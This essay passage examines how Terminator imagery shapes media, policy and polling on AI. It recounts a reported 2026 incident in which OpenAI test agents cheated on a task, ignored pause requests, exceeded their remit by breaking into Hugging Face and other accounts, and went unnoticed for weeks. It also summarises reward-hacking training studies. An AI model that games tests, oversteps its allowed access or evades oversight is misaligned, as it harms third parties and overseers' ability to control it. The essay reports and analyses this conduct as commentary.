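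Skynet is also a single mind with a plan, while the agents often interfered with each other. One complained on the message board that others had ignored its requests to pause. No machine in the first two *Terminator* films refuses to join the war on ethical grounds unless someone has reprogrammed it, but some of the agents refused to take part. One wrote in its reasoning, "Clearly unethical. We won't," and a few acted to stop private data from leaving Hugging Face.

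Kellman and Bahr write that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". They also misremember Skynet as sending an army of cyborgs into the past, when it sends only one in each of the first two films. The mistake hardly matters in a news story, but it suggests that people who invoke Skynet often rely on a general impression rather than on the film itself.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used the film to reassure people. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he wrote that the system wasn't trying to take over the world like the Terminator but "just trying to cheat on a test", which he found a bit less scary, though he still called the incident a wake-up call. He also wrote, before the August account, that the system had not set itself any goals. OpenAI later found that some agents had drifted away from their tasks and started working for what they called the "swarm", although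 they were still very far from wanting to rule anyone.

### Who gains from a rogue machine?

Some critics think the dramatic framing benefits OpenAI. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that companies gain from science fiction associations when they describe their products as almost alive. He summed up the message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, argued in Hindustan Times' *'Primarily a PR story'* that OpenAI has been calling its technology dangerous since it held back the GPT-2 model in 2019. He said the warnings are meant to tell investors that the technology is powerful.

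Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, called the idea of a marketing stunt "ridiculous", because OpenAI had lost control of its models and taken days to notice. OpenAI can't have made up the attack, since Hugging Face disclosed it first and reported it to the police. The August account also includes details that no marketing department would choose to publish, such as the ignored signs in May and OpenAI's decision to keep its largest planned training run on hold. But critics are still right that a company can benefit from the way it presents a real failure.

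The dispute continued when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the story as the rise and fall of "agent civilizations", with agents that felt frustration and sacrificed themselves. Patel compared two of them to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) objects that such language, even the word "rogue", makes readers forget that OpenAI failed to use proper safeguards. Patel replied that the agents' behaviour is hard to understand without words for intention and collaboration.

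Patel is right about some of these words. Saying that an agent was "trying to pass the test" is useful because it helps predict that the agent will keep looking for answers wherever they might be. Saying that it felt frustrated doesn't improve the prediction, and there is no evidence that it's true. Olson's remedy would also be hard to apply strictly, because some of the drama was in the agents' own messages, where they called themselves a swarm before any journalist did.

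A story about a dangerous machine doesn't have to excuse its makers either. *Terminator 2* spends a good part of its running time on the engineer whose work leads to Skynet. Olson's complaint, like Bryson's about "killer robots", applies to people who borrow the machine from the film and leave out Cyberdyne, the company that makes it.

The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* uses another image, a bear. A bear that wanders into a kitchen is dangerous without being evil, and the sensible response is to lock the door. The article reports that the agents had also used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on other services, and quotes a Georgetown researcher who compared this to a front door left open. The bear image fits those four accounts better than Hugging Face, where the agents found previously unknown weaknesses.

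### Generals and presidents

Military officials were using the films long before 2026. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the American armed forces, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum". According to WTOP, the conundrum is that machines may be able to make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the law. Selva described such a machine as a Terminator with "no conscience". A year later he told senators that he didn't think it reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life.

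Selva used the film to make an abstract question sound urgent without suggesting that a machine would rebel. But "Terminator" can also blur the difference between two problems. One is an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong people while doing exactly what its commander wanted, in which case the commander is responsible. The other is a system that escapes its commander's control. Rules written for one problem may do nothing about the other.

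A Reddit user quoted in the same story showed the same confusion about Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants, joking that Skynet had arrived under "a pleasant name". The Israeli military says analysts check the system's suggestions independently before a strike. If their checks are careless, people may die because of a bad score, but unlike the humans in Skynet's story, the people in charge would still be able to say no and would be failing to do so.

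Ten years after Selva's remark, another Pentagon official used the film to dismiss the subject. In early 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic fell out over a contract. Emil Michael, who spoke for the department, complained to Pirate Wires that leaks about the talks had concentrated on mass surveillance and the "autonomous weapons Skynet scary world". Michael used the word "Skynet" in place of an argument. It implies that people who worry about autonomous weapons got the idea from films, though Selva had raised much the same worry from inside the Pentagon.

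Films have occasionally caught the attention of US presidents. Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war, that Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983 and asked his most senior general whether anyone could break into the country's most sensitive computers. The general came back a week later and told him the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security. In 2023 Joe Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain, not long before he signed an executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't been worried already, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

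These anecdotes matter because surveys and experiments measure averages, and a film that leaves 2,000 ordinary viewers unmoved could still change policy if it prompts one president to ask a question. *WarGames* prompted Reagan's question, but his general answered it after a week of enquiries, and the directive dealt with intruders rather than with computers that start wars. Biden's staff had also been working on AI before the film he saw came out.

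### A kill switch for Skynet

Two days after OpenAI's admission, the congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, and a company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day.

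WCBM's *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026) reprints a column from the conservative site Townhall that opens with an AI that "turns into Skynet". The columnist fairly lists what could trigger an order under the bill, including an AI that sabotages shutdown commands or causes ten deaths, then jokes that robots sent through time to kill John Connor would presumably count too. His main objection is to the power the bill would give the government. That objection is serious, but he jokes about the danger instead of weighing the objection against it.

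Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) opposes the bill without jokes. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, says companies might do the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety. He also says the system was "directed to do something, and then did it". This is only partly true, because OpenAI had directed its agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face.

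The break-in is a better argument against relying on a switch. In *Terminator 2* the operators know something is wrong but can't turn the machine off. OpenAI's operators were able to turn theirs off and eventually did, but for weeks nobody in charge knew they should. OpenAI believes that the monitoring system it was running by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The bill would help indirectly by requiring companies to report incidents within 15 days.

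But the bill might not have applied to this incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "structured testing". The OpenAI agents were in a test, and the main model was for internal use only. In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the end of the year.

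Anyone who pictures the danger as Skynet will naturally ask who can shut the system down, but may not think to ask who is reading its logs. Still, it would be an overstatement to say that *Terminator 2* produced a badly aimed bill, because people wanted off switches on dangerous machines long before 1991, and for good reason.

### Campaigners who avoid the film

The films both help and hinder campaigners. Charli Carpenter, whose survey found that the label "killer robots" made almost no difference to opinion, also interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and watched them at work. In *Rethinking the Political/-Science-/Fiction Nexus* (2016), she treats science fiction as part of the setting in which they operate, since officials, journalists and audiences already have it in mind. Campaigners can decide whether to mention the Terminator first, but they can't stop people from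 thinking of it.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots chose a name that evokes fictional robots, and posed a mock robot for photographers in central London when it began in 2013. Its arguments, however, came from the laws of war. It argued that a machine can't judge whether a soldier is surrendering, and that nobody may be answerable if the machine gets this wrong. The name attracts press coverage, but it also makes it easy for opponents to dismiss such weapons as science fiction.

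In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a newspaper article about the risks of AI, using the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer, as the occasion. They warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction could be the worst mistake in history. They relied on a science fiction film to draw attention to the article, but also had to persuade people that the subject was real.

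Campaigners can also make a different kind of film. In 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, released *Slaughterbots*, a short drama in which small drones recognise faces and kill students and politicians. The drones do exactly what someone has told them to do, which is much closer to what the campaigners fear than androids that become self-aware. Although these machines are more realistic, Paul Scharre, a former soldier who writes about autonomous weapons, objected that the plot depends on unlikely assumptions, such as governments that mass-produce the drones and never develop a defence against them.

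### Pictures of robots

News editors have nothing to photograph for a story about AI. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, consisted of text and commands on rented computers. Readers recognise a metal skeleton with red eyes, and they see immediately that the article is about a threat.

Tegmark complains on the Future of Life Institute's website about articles illustrated with an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. He writes that these articles sum up the scenario that AI researchers *don't* worry about. In 2022, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan analysed more than 50 news articles on AI and listed 18 common faults. One was a milder form of the same habit, putting pictures of humanoid robots beside articles that have nothing to do with robots.

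Better Images of AI, a project begun in 2021, offers editors free alternatives, many of which show the people, data and machinery involved. They are more accurate, but editors have to accept that readers may need a moment to understand them. In the Delaware experiment, pictures of Skynet and Ultron had no detectable effect on their own and seemed to matter only alongside a threatening text. If the same is true of newspapers, a better picture will do little to improve a bad article. The stronger reason to change the pictures is that a picture of a humanoid robot gives readers the wrong idea of what the article is about.

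### Should anyone use the comparison?

The case for "Skynet" is that people understand it. Listeners who hear the word know at once that a system has acted on its own and against its owners' wishes, whereas they learn very little from hearing that agents obtained credentials through a shared software service. Willison (2026) gets the same benefit from his title, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. He writes mainly for other programmers, so the comparison with fiction evidently helps even an expert audience. James Cameron goes further and says in a 2024 video that "the Skynet problem" is "an actual thing".

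The case against mentioning Skynet is partly that it invites ridicule, as Michael and the Townhall column show. Once a danger is named after a film, an opponent can respond to the film instead of the danger. Some researchers therefore never mention Skynet, but that offers limited protection because opponents can bring it up themselves. In the Townhall column, a critic of the bill did so, though nothing he quoted from Lieu mentioned it.

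A less obvious problem is that these images can falsely reassure people. If the standard for a dangerous AI is a machine that wants to exterminate humanity, almost everything else will seem tame. Hindustan Times contrasted the vision of a rogue Skynet with a reality it called "far less theatrical", in which software had automated the search for weaknesses in a network. That description is accurate but incomplete, and it makes it easy to overlook how serious the event was. Thousands of automated actions had hit a company that nobody had told the agents to attack.

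The Royal Society warned in its 2018 report on portrayals of AI that exaggerated hopes and exaggerated fears can both distort public debate and, through it, funding and regulation. It recommended a wider range of stories and more opportunities for researchers and the public to discuss what they want from AI, rather than simply having scientists correct the films. This advice is sensible but slow to take effect, and it is little help to a reporter who has an hour to explain what has happened at OpenAI.

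A reporter in that position can still say which part of the film applies. Readers can check a claim such as "Like Skynet, the agents did something their operators had not intended, and the operators found out late." This takes one more line than "Skynet is here", but it gives an opponent much less to ridicule because it doesn't also evoke the film's awakening, hatred and war.

### Paying for kinder stories

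Some organisations have tried to supply the hopeful stories that the students in Budapest lacked. Ed Finn's centre at Arizona State produced *Hieroglyph* (2014), an anthology of science fiction about ambitious projects that might work. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute offered up to $100,000 in prizes for descriptions of the year 2045. The rules required a world where AI had been as capable as people for at least five years, there had been no major war or other global catastrophe, and the future looked bright. Each entry had to include a year-by-year timeline, two stories about a day in someone's life, and answers to questions about how its world worked.

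The timeline is the most useful requirement. Writing that machines have cured cancer and everyone is happy is much easier than saying what happened in 2031 to make that possible. The contest therefore asked for something close to the backcasting that Vicsek and Pinter recommend. But the entrants probably learned most from it, and they were already interested enough to spend weeks on it.

Google has far more money and a more obvious interest. In 2025 it announced "AI on Screen", a programme of short films made with the production company Range Media Partners and meant to portray AI as less nightmarish than Hollywood usually does. The first two films were *Sweetwater*, in which a man visits his childhood home and finds a hologram of his dead mother, and *Lucid*, in which an unhappy couple risk everything on a device that lets them share a dream. Neither plot is especially cheerful, and neither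 is about an agent that does a job, stays within its limits and stops when told, so viewers who wanted to imagine one would still have to rely on Rosey.

There is very little evidence that any of this changes what people expect. The number of contest entries or film viewers doesn't measure beliefs. The closest test is the experiment with *Robot and Frank*, which gave students a better idea of what a robot carer might be like but did not clearly make them more willing to use one. If sponsored films work the same way, they could help close the imagination gap without bringing their sponsors customers. Audiences may also be warier of a hopeful film about AI if they know that an AI company paid for it.

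Stories also matter to AI developers because language models learn from them. A model that has read thousands of accounts of treacherous machines might behave like one when told that it is an AI. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained models on invented documents that discussed whether its Claude models cheat but gave no examples of how to do it. This alone changed how often the models cheated. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues added documents during the first stage of training. Documents about AI systems behaving badly made a model choose bad actions more often, while documents about well-behaved AI cut its rate of such choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers wrote the added documents themselves,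 so the results don't show what *The Terminator* has done to any model. Stories may not have had much to do with the attack on Hugging Face either. OpenAI names cheating and the agents' persistence at seemingly impossible tasks as primary drivers, and it thinks training may have contributed by rewarding some of the cheating.

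## Do public fears about AI match what the films show?

Films about AI often show machines that turn on people. Many people fear this, but in polls that offer a choice of concerns, they tend to worry more about lost jobs, scams and what other people will do with AI.

### Eight hopes and fears in Britain

For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people through an online panel and weighted the results to match the British population. They asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots. Some gave a feeling, such as "scary" or "creepy", instead of a description. Only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*.

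Everyone who had heard of AI then read a definition of it and rated eight statements about what AI might do, shown in random order. The researchers took the statements from the four pairs of hopes and fears that Cave and Dihal had found in 300 works, and did not label any as good or bad. People rated their feelings about each statement from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). In the table, ratings of 1 to 3 count as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited. People also rated likelihood on a similar scale, and those ratings are grouped the same way.

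| AI might … | Excited | Concerned | Think it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier by doing more tasks (ease) | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Let people live forever (immortality) | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons (dominance) | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Become the perfect friend (gratification) | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Replace people in jobs, relationships and social life (obsolescence) | 8% | 51% | 35% |
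| Make people prefer AI to human company (alienation) | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Make people more machine than human (inhumanity) | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Let computers become more powerful than people (uprising) | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Only the prospects of an easier life and a longer life excited more people than they worried. Even the easier life that the robot maid represents excited fewer than a third. Smarter weapons and a perfect friend worried more people than they excited, though Cave and Dihal had classed both as hopes.

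The idea of an AI uprising worried 45% of people, and 30% thought it likely, against 16% who thought it unlikely. In each age group, between 20% and 23% expected it to affect them in their lifetime. These figures may not show a widespread fear of Skynet, because the statement people rated was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which doesn't mention rebellion, weapons or a machine with its own plans. Someone could agree with it because they lost to a chess program, or because banks already let software decide who gets a loan.

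About 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Loss of control is also a theme of films such as *Terminator 2*, but these people were mostly complaining about companies and government rather than machines. About 30% said nobody wanted their views, and one wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" Others said that they were too old to matter, that they lacked the expertise, or that technology can't be stopped.

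Cave and colleagues found that 39% of people with lower incomes and less education had heard of the idea of an AI uprising, compared with 47% of others. This surprised them, because British tabloids often print a picture of the Terminator beside news about AI. The finding is some evidence against the claim that tabloids have spread the fear, though it doesn't show how the pictures affect readers who notice them.

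### What Americans said in 2026

American pollsters have asked about AI far more often since then, and more Americans are negative than positive. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that all used random samples. In June 2026, Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more excited, more concerned, or both equally. Only 9% were more excited, 52% were more concerned, and 37% chose both equally. In March, Quinnipiac had asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, with no middle answer, and 34% chose good and 55% chose harm. The wording greatly changed the share of positive answers but barely changed the share of negative ones.

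Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes the question closest to the plot of a *Terminator* film: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" When asked in September, 38% of respondents said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%.

A person can give either answer without expecting a catastrophe. The words "future", "could" and "potentially" cover even unlikely outcomes, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be very concerned about it. Pollsters who ask about likelihood get smaller numbers. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults that same month, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in early summer, reported in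 Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

In that last poll, 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high, which leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did. So most of the voters who called AI a top issue didn't think extinction was likely. Like the students in Budapest, people can hold a frightening idea about AI without treating it as something that will happen to them.

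The September figures are similar to those from three years earlier, so the break-in at Hugging Face in July may not explain them. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes a July 2023 survey of 1,001 voters in which about three in four, in both parties, believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The question was different and a group that favours caution on AI commissioned the poll, so the two figures can't measure a trend, but they suggest that the concern was already common before agents made the news.

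In October the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago reported that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, who brought up a film himself: "There was a movie called 'Terminator,' where the robots came back and killed everybody." But his main worry was his job. He described that worry in more detail than the film, picturing a line of self-driving trucks running up and down the I-35 motorway all day and night.

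### Agents, or the people who use them?

The Skynet story is about agentic risk, in which the AI system itself chooses the harmful action. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen.

A third of the public is still a large group, and a forced choice doesn't show how many people worry about both dangers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In the forced choice, though, more people picked the danger shown in *Slaughterbots*, where drones kill on somebody's orders.

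These questions all concern harm to people or to humanity, so they reveal little about how people view everyday autonomy. Someone may have no fear of a machine uprising and still want an agent to ask before it deletes their email, as Summer Yue did. The nearest evidence is an August survey from Rutgers, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), whose title gives its main result. In the survey, 59% wanted strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks, and 25% preferred minimal regulation to encourage innovation. A better question about agents would specify a task, what the agent could do without approval, and whether anyone could undo the agent's actions.

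### Where takeover ranks among the fears

AI takeover ranks well down the list when people rate many dangers separately. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* describes a study by Clearer Thinking, which makes tools for better reasoning. In October 2025, the organisation recruited 403 Americans online and asked them to rate 16 possible concerns from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). The concerns appeared in random order, each with a short explanation.

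| Rank | Concern |
|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation |
| 3 | Authoritarian control |
| 4 | Loss of jobs |
| 5 | Concentration of power |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons |
| 7 | Handing more and more control to AI |
| 13 | Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people |
| 16 | Suffering by AI systems |

The first three items involve people using AI to deceive or control other people. The superintelligence item came 13th, and people worried about it less than about fake videos, even though the explanation they read for it was the most frightening. It described a machine that stops anyone from switching it off because it couldn't make money while off, and it ended with the possible death of all life on Earth.

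The ranks exaggerate the differences. The top three concerns scored clearly higher than the bottom twelve, but many of those below the top three were too close to rank reliably. The average for superintelligence was above 2 ("somewhat concerned"). Takeover was also split between two items. The one about gradually handing over control, which is closer to what many researchers fear, ranked six places higher than the one about a superintelligence.

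People may also be "concerned" about a danger because it seems severe, likely or close, and the ranking doesn't separate these reasons. Someone whose grandmother has just sent money to a scammer who used a cloned voice has good reason to rank scams first, even if they think an AI takeover would be far worse. The participants were volunteers from a recruitment site, so they may not be typical of Americans.

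Worry about jobs came fourth in this study, but it ranks first in much of the polling. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71% of adults expected AI to leave the country with fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more. Cave and Dihal matched this fear with the robot maid, but Rosey gives viewers little reason to think about it, because nobody on screen was paid to do the Jetsons' housework before she arrived.

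### Doraemon and the Terminator

People often explain differences between countries' attitudes to robots by the stories each country tells. Japanese children grow up with Doraemon, a blue robot cat who has been a comic and cartoon character since 1969. A descendant of a hapless schoolboy called Nobita sends Doraemon back from the future to improve the boy's life, whereas Skynet sends the Terminator back to prevent a boy's birth. Doraemon lives with Nobita's family and lends him gadgets from a pocket on his stomach, which often cause trouble, usually because Nobita uses them foolishly. If stories set national attitudes, the Japanese should be fond of robots and Americans should be afraid of them.

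Cave and colleagues offer some support for this, citing evidence that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive than the British about AI as a friend, which is roughly what Doraemon is to Nobita. But when Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave 467 people in seven countries a questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots in 2007, the Americans were the most positive, the Mexicans were the most negative, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half of the participants came from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so they were hardly typical of their countries. Still, the result is nearly the reverse of what the theory predicts for Japan and the United States, the two countries it is usually about.

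Ipsos, a polling company, made a much broader comparison in a 2026 survey of 32 countries. According to the German press release *Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026), 64% of people in the Asia-Pacific region said AI excited them and 39% said it made them nervous. In Europe the figures were 39% and 56%, and in North America 47% and 50%. The release names China, India, Indonesia and Thailand as countries where people mostly see AI as an opportunity. *Doraemon* is popular in several of them, which could support the theory, but people there also watch Hollywood films, and Americans had friendly robots too, such as Rosey, R2-D2 and WALL-E. Testing the theory would require at least knowing what respondents watched, which they did not report in this survey.

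Germany is a difficult case for the idea that films make people afraid of AI. Verlag Strohmayer's *Ipsos KI-Monitor* (2026) reports that the share of Germans excited about products that use AI fell from 45% to 37% in a year. If Hollywood had frightened them, nervousness should have risen, but it fell too, from 46% to 41%. The stories Germans know also can't have changed much in a year. Germans were barely more nervous than the average for Asia-Pacific, so the difference was mainly lower excitement rather than fear.

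### Income, trust and experience

Wealth is one rival explanation. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that a Gallup survey of 37 countries found more optimism than concern overall, but high levels of worry in the West. People in richer countries with many daily AI users tended to be more afraid of the future. Gallup calls this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West", and *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) also describes it. People in a fast-growing country may have seen new technology arrive with better wages, while people in a rich one may think mostly about what they could lose.

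Within the Ipsos sample, though, people with higher incomes were the least nervous, according to Computer Weekly's *61% dos brasileiros não confiam totalmente nas ferramentas de IA* (2026). This can be true even if richer countries are more nervous overall. For example, 30% of better-off people and 40% of everyone else might be nervous about AI in a poor country, compared with 50% and 60% in a rich one. The better-off would be calmer in both countries, but the rich country would still be more nervous. Something about rich countries other than personal income must therefore explain why they worry more.

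Trust in government could be part of the explanation. In a KPMG study from early 2023, cited by Axios, 86% of people in China were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, as were 70% in India and 60% in Singapore, compared with 49% in the United States, 47% in Japan and 45% in Britain. Japan is close to the Western countries on this measure, despite what its children watch. The figures are older than the Ipsos survey, and some people in China may be reluctant to criticise their government to a pollster. Distrust of companies may also matter. In a Quinnipiac University Poll in September, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

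Experience with AI is harder to assess, because people can use it without benefiting from it. In the Ipsos survey, 38% of German workers said AI had saved them time at work in the past year, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 62%, and the share was at least 80% in China, India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. The countries where AI has been useful are therefore largely the enthusiastic ones, though enthusiasts may also be quicker to say that a tool saved them time.

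Using AI doesn't seem to be enough to ease people's worries about it. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans. Young people in the Ipsos survey reported both the most excitement (56%) and the most anxiety (52%). They use AI at work more than older people do, and they are the most likely to think it could take their job within five years.

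Countries also differ in how readily people agree with statements in a questionnaire, and online panels in poorer countries tend to reach better-educated people in cities. With so many differences and only a few dozen countries to compare, nobody can say how much of the gap each difference explains. Worry about work is not limited to the audiences of one film industry. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a different 37-country survey in which people were pessimistic about jobs and inequality.

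### From resemblance to cause

People who blame films for the fear of AI usually rely on the resemblance between the two, which is weak evidence, partly because pollsters write the scenarios. In "Scary Robots", people rated statements that the researchers had drawn largely from fiction, so the fears they reported were bound to resemble it. When they described AI in their own words, they hardly mentioned fiction.

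Public fears could also shape the films. A studio that wants to frighten an audience will choose something people already find frightening. Čapek's audiences knew about strikes and mechanised war before they saw a robot, and Cameron's had lived for decades with the threat of nuclear missiles. The film and the fear may look alike because they come from the same events. Today some of those events involve AI. Someone who read in July that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company could worry about agents escaping control without having seen *Terminator 2*.

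The resemblance between the public's fear of AI and the films is only weak evidence that the films caused the fear. Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely that they did and that they didn't. If they did, the chance that the fear would look like the films is perhaps 90%. If they didn't, the chance is still high, say 80%, because film-makers borrow common fears. Seeing the resemblance then raises the chance that films are responsible from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. The numbers are invented, but the answer stays close to 50% whenever the resemblance is almost equally likely in both cases.

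In *The Terminator*, the machine imitates the voice of Sarah Connor's mother on the telephone, and Sarah tells it where she is hiding. Forty years later, criminals clone relatives' voices, and Americans rank AI scams near the top of their fears. The scene closely resembles these scams, but the film is an unlikely source of the fear, since people have heard about real victims.

Expectations that include details found only in fiction would be better evidence of a film's influence. If people expected an AI to become dangerous the moment it became self-aware, or to send soldiers with metal skeletons, a film would be the most likely source, as it was for the British focus group that thought clones would blink in unison. The 2026 polls don't test for such details.

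The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in the summer of 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew's wording was slightly different in 2021, but that can't explain the jump, which came later. Skynet had been in cinemas since 1984, so it can't by itself explain why concern rose by 14 points in about eight months. ChatGPT had come out two weeks before the December survey, and news about AI multiplied afterwards. A few new films about dangerous AI also appeared in those months, including the *Mission: Impossible* film that Joe Biden watched, but far more people encountered AI through the news or a chatbot.

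Old films could still have contributed if the news reminded people of them. A reader with no picture of a rogue machine might have paid little attention to the warnings of 2023, while one who grew up with Skynet might have taken them seriously, or laughed at them. To test this, pollsters would have had to ask the same people about films before ChatGPT came out and about AI afterwards. The Delaware team asked about both, but it sent out its last questionnaire in 2020.
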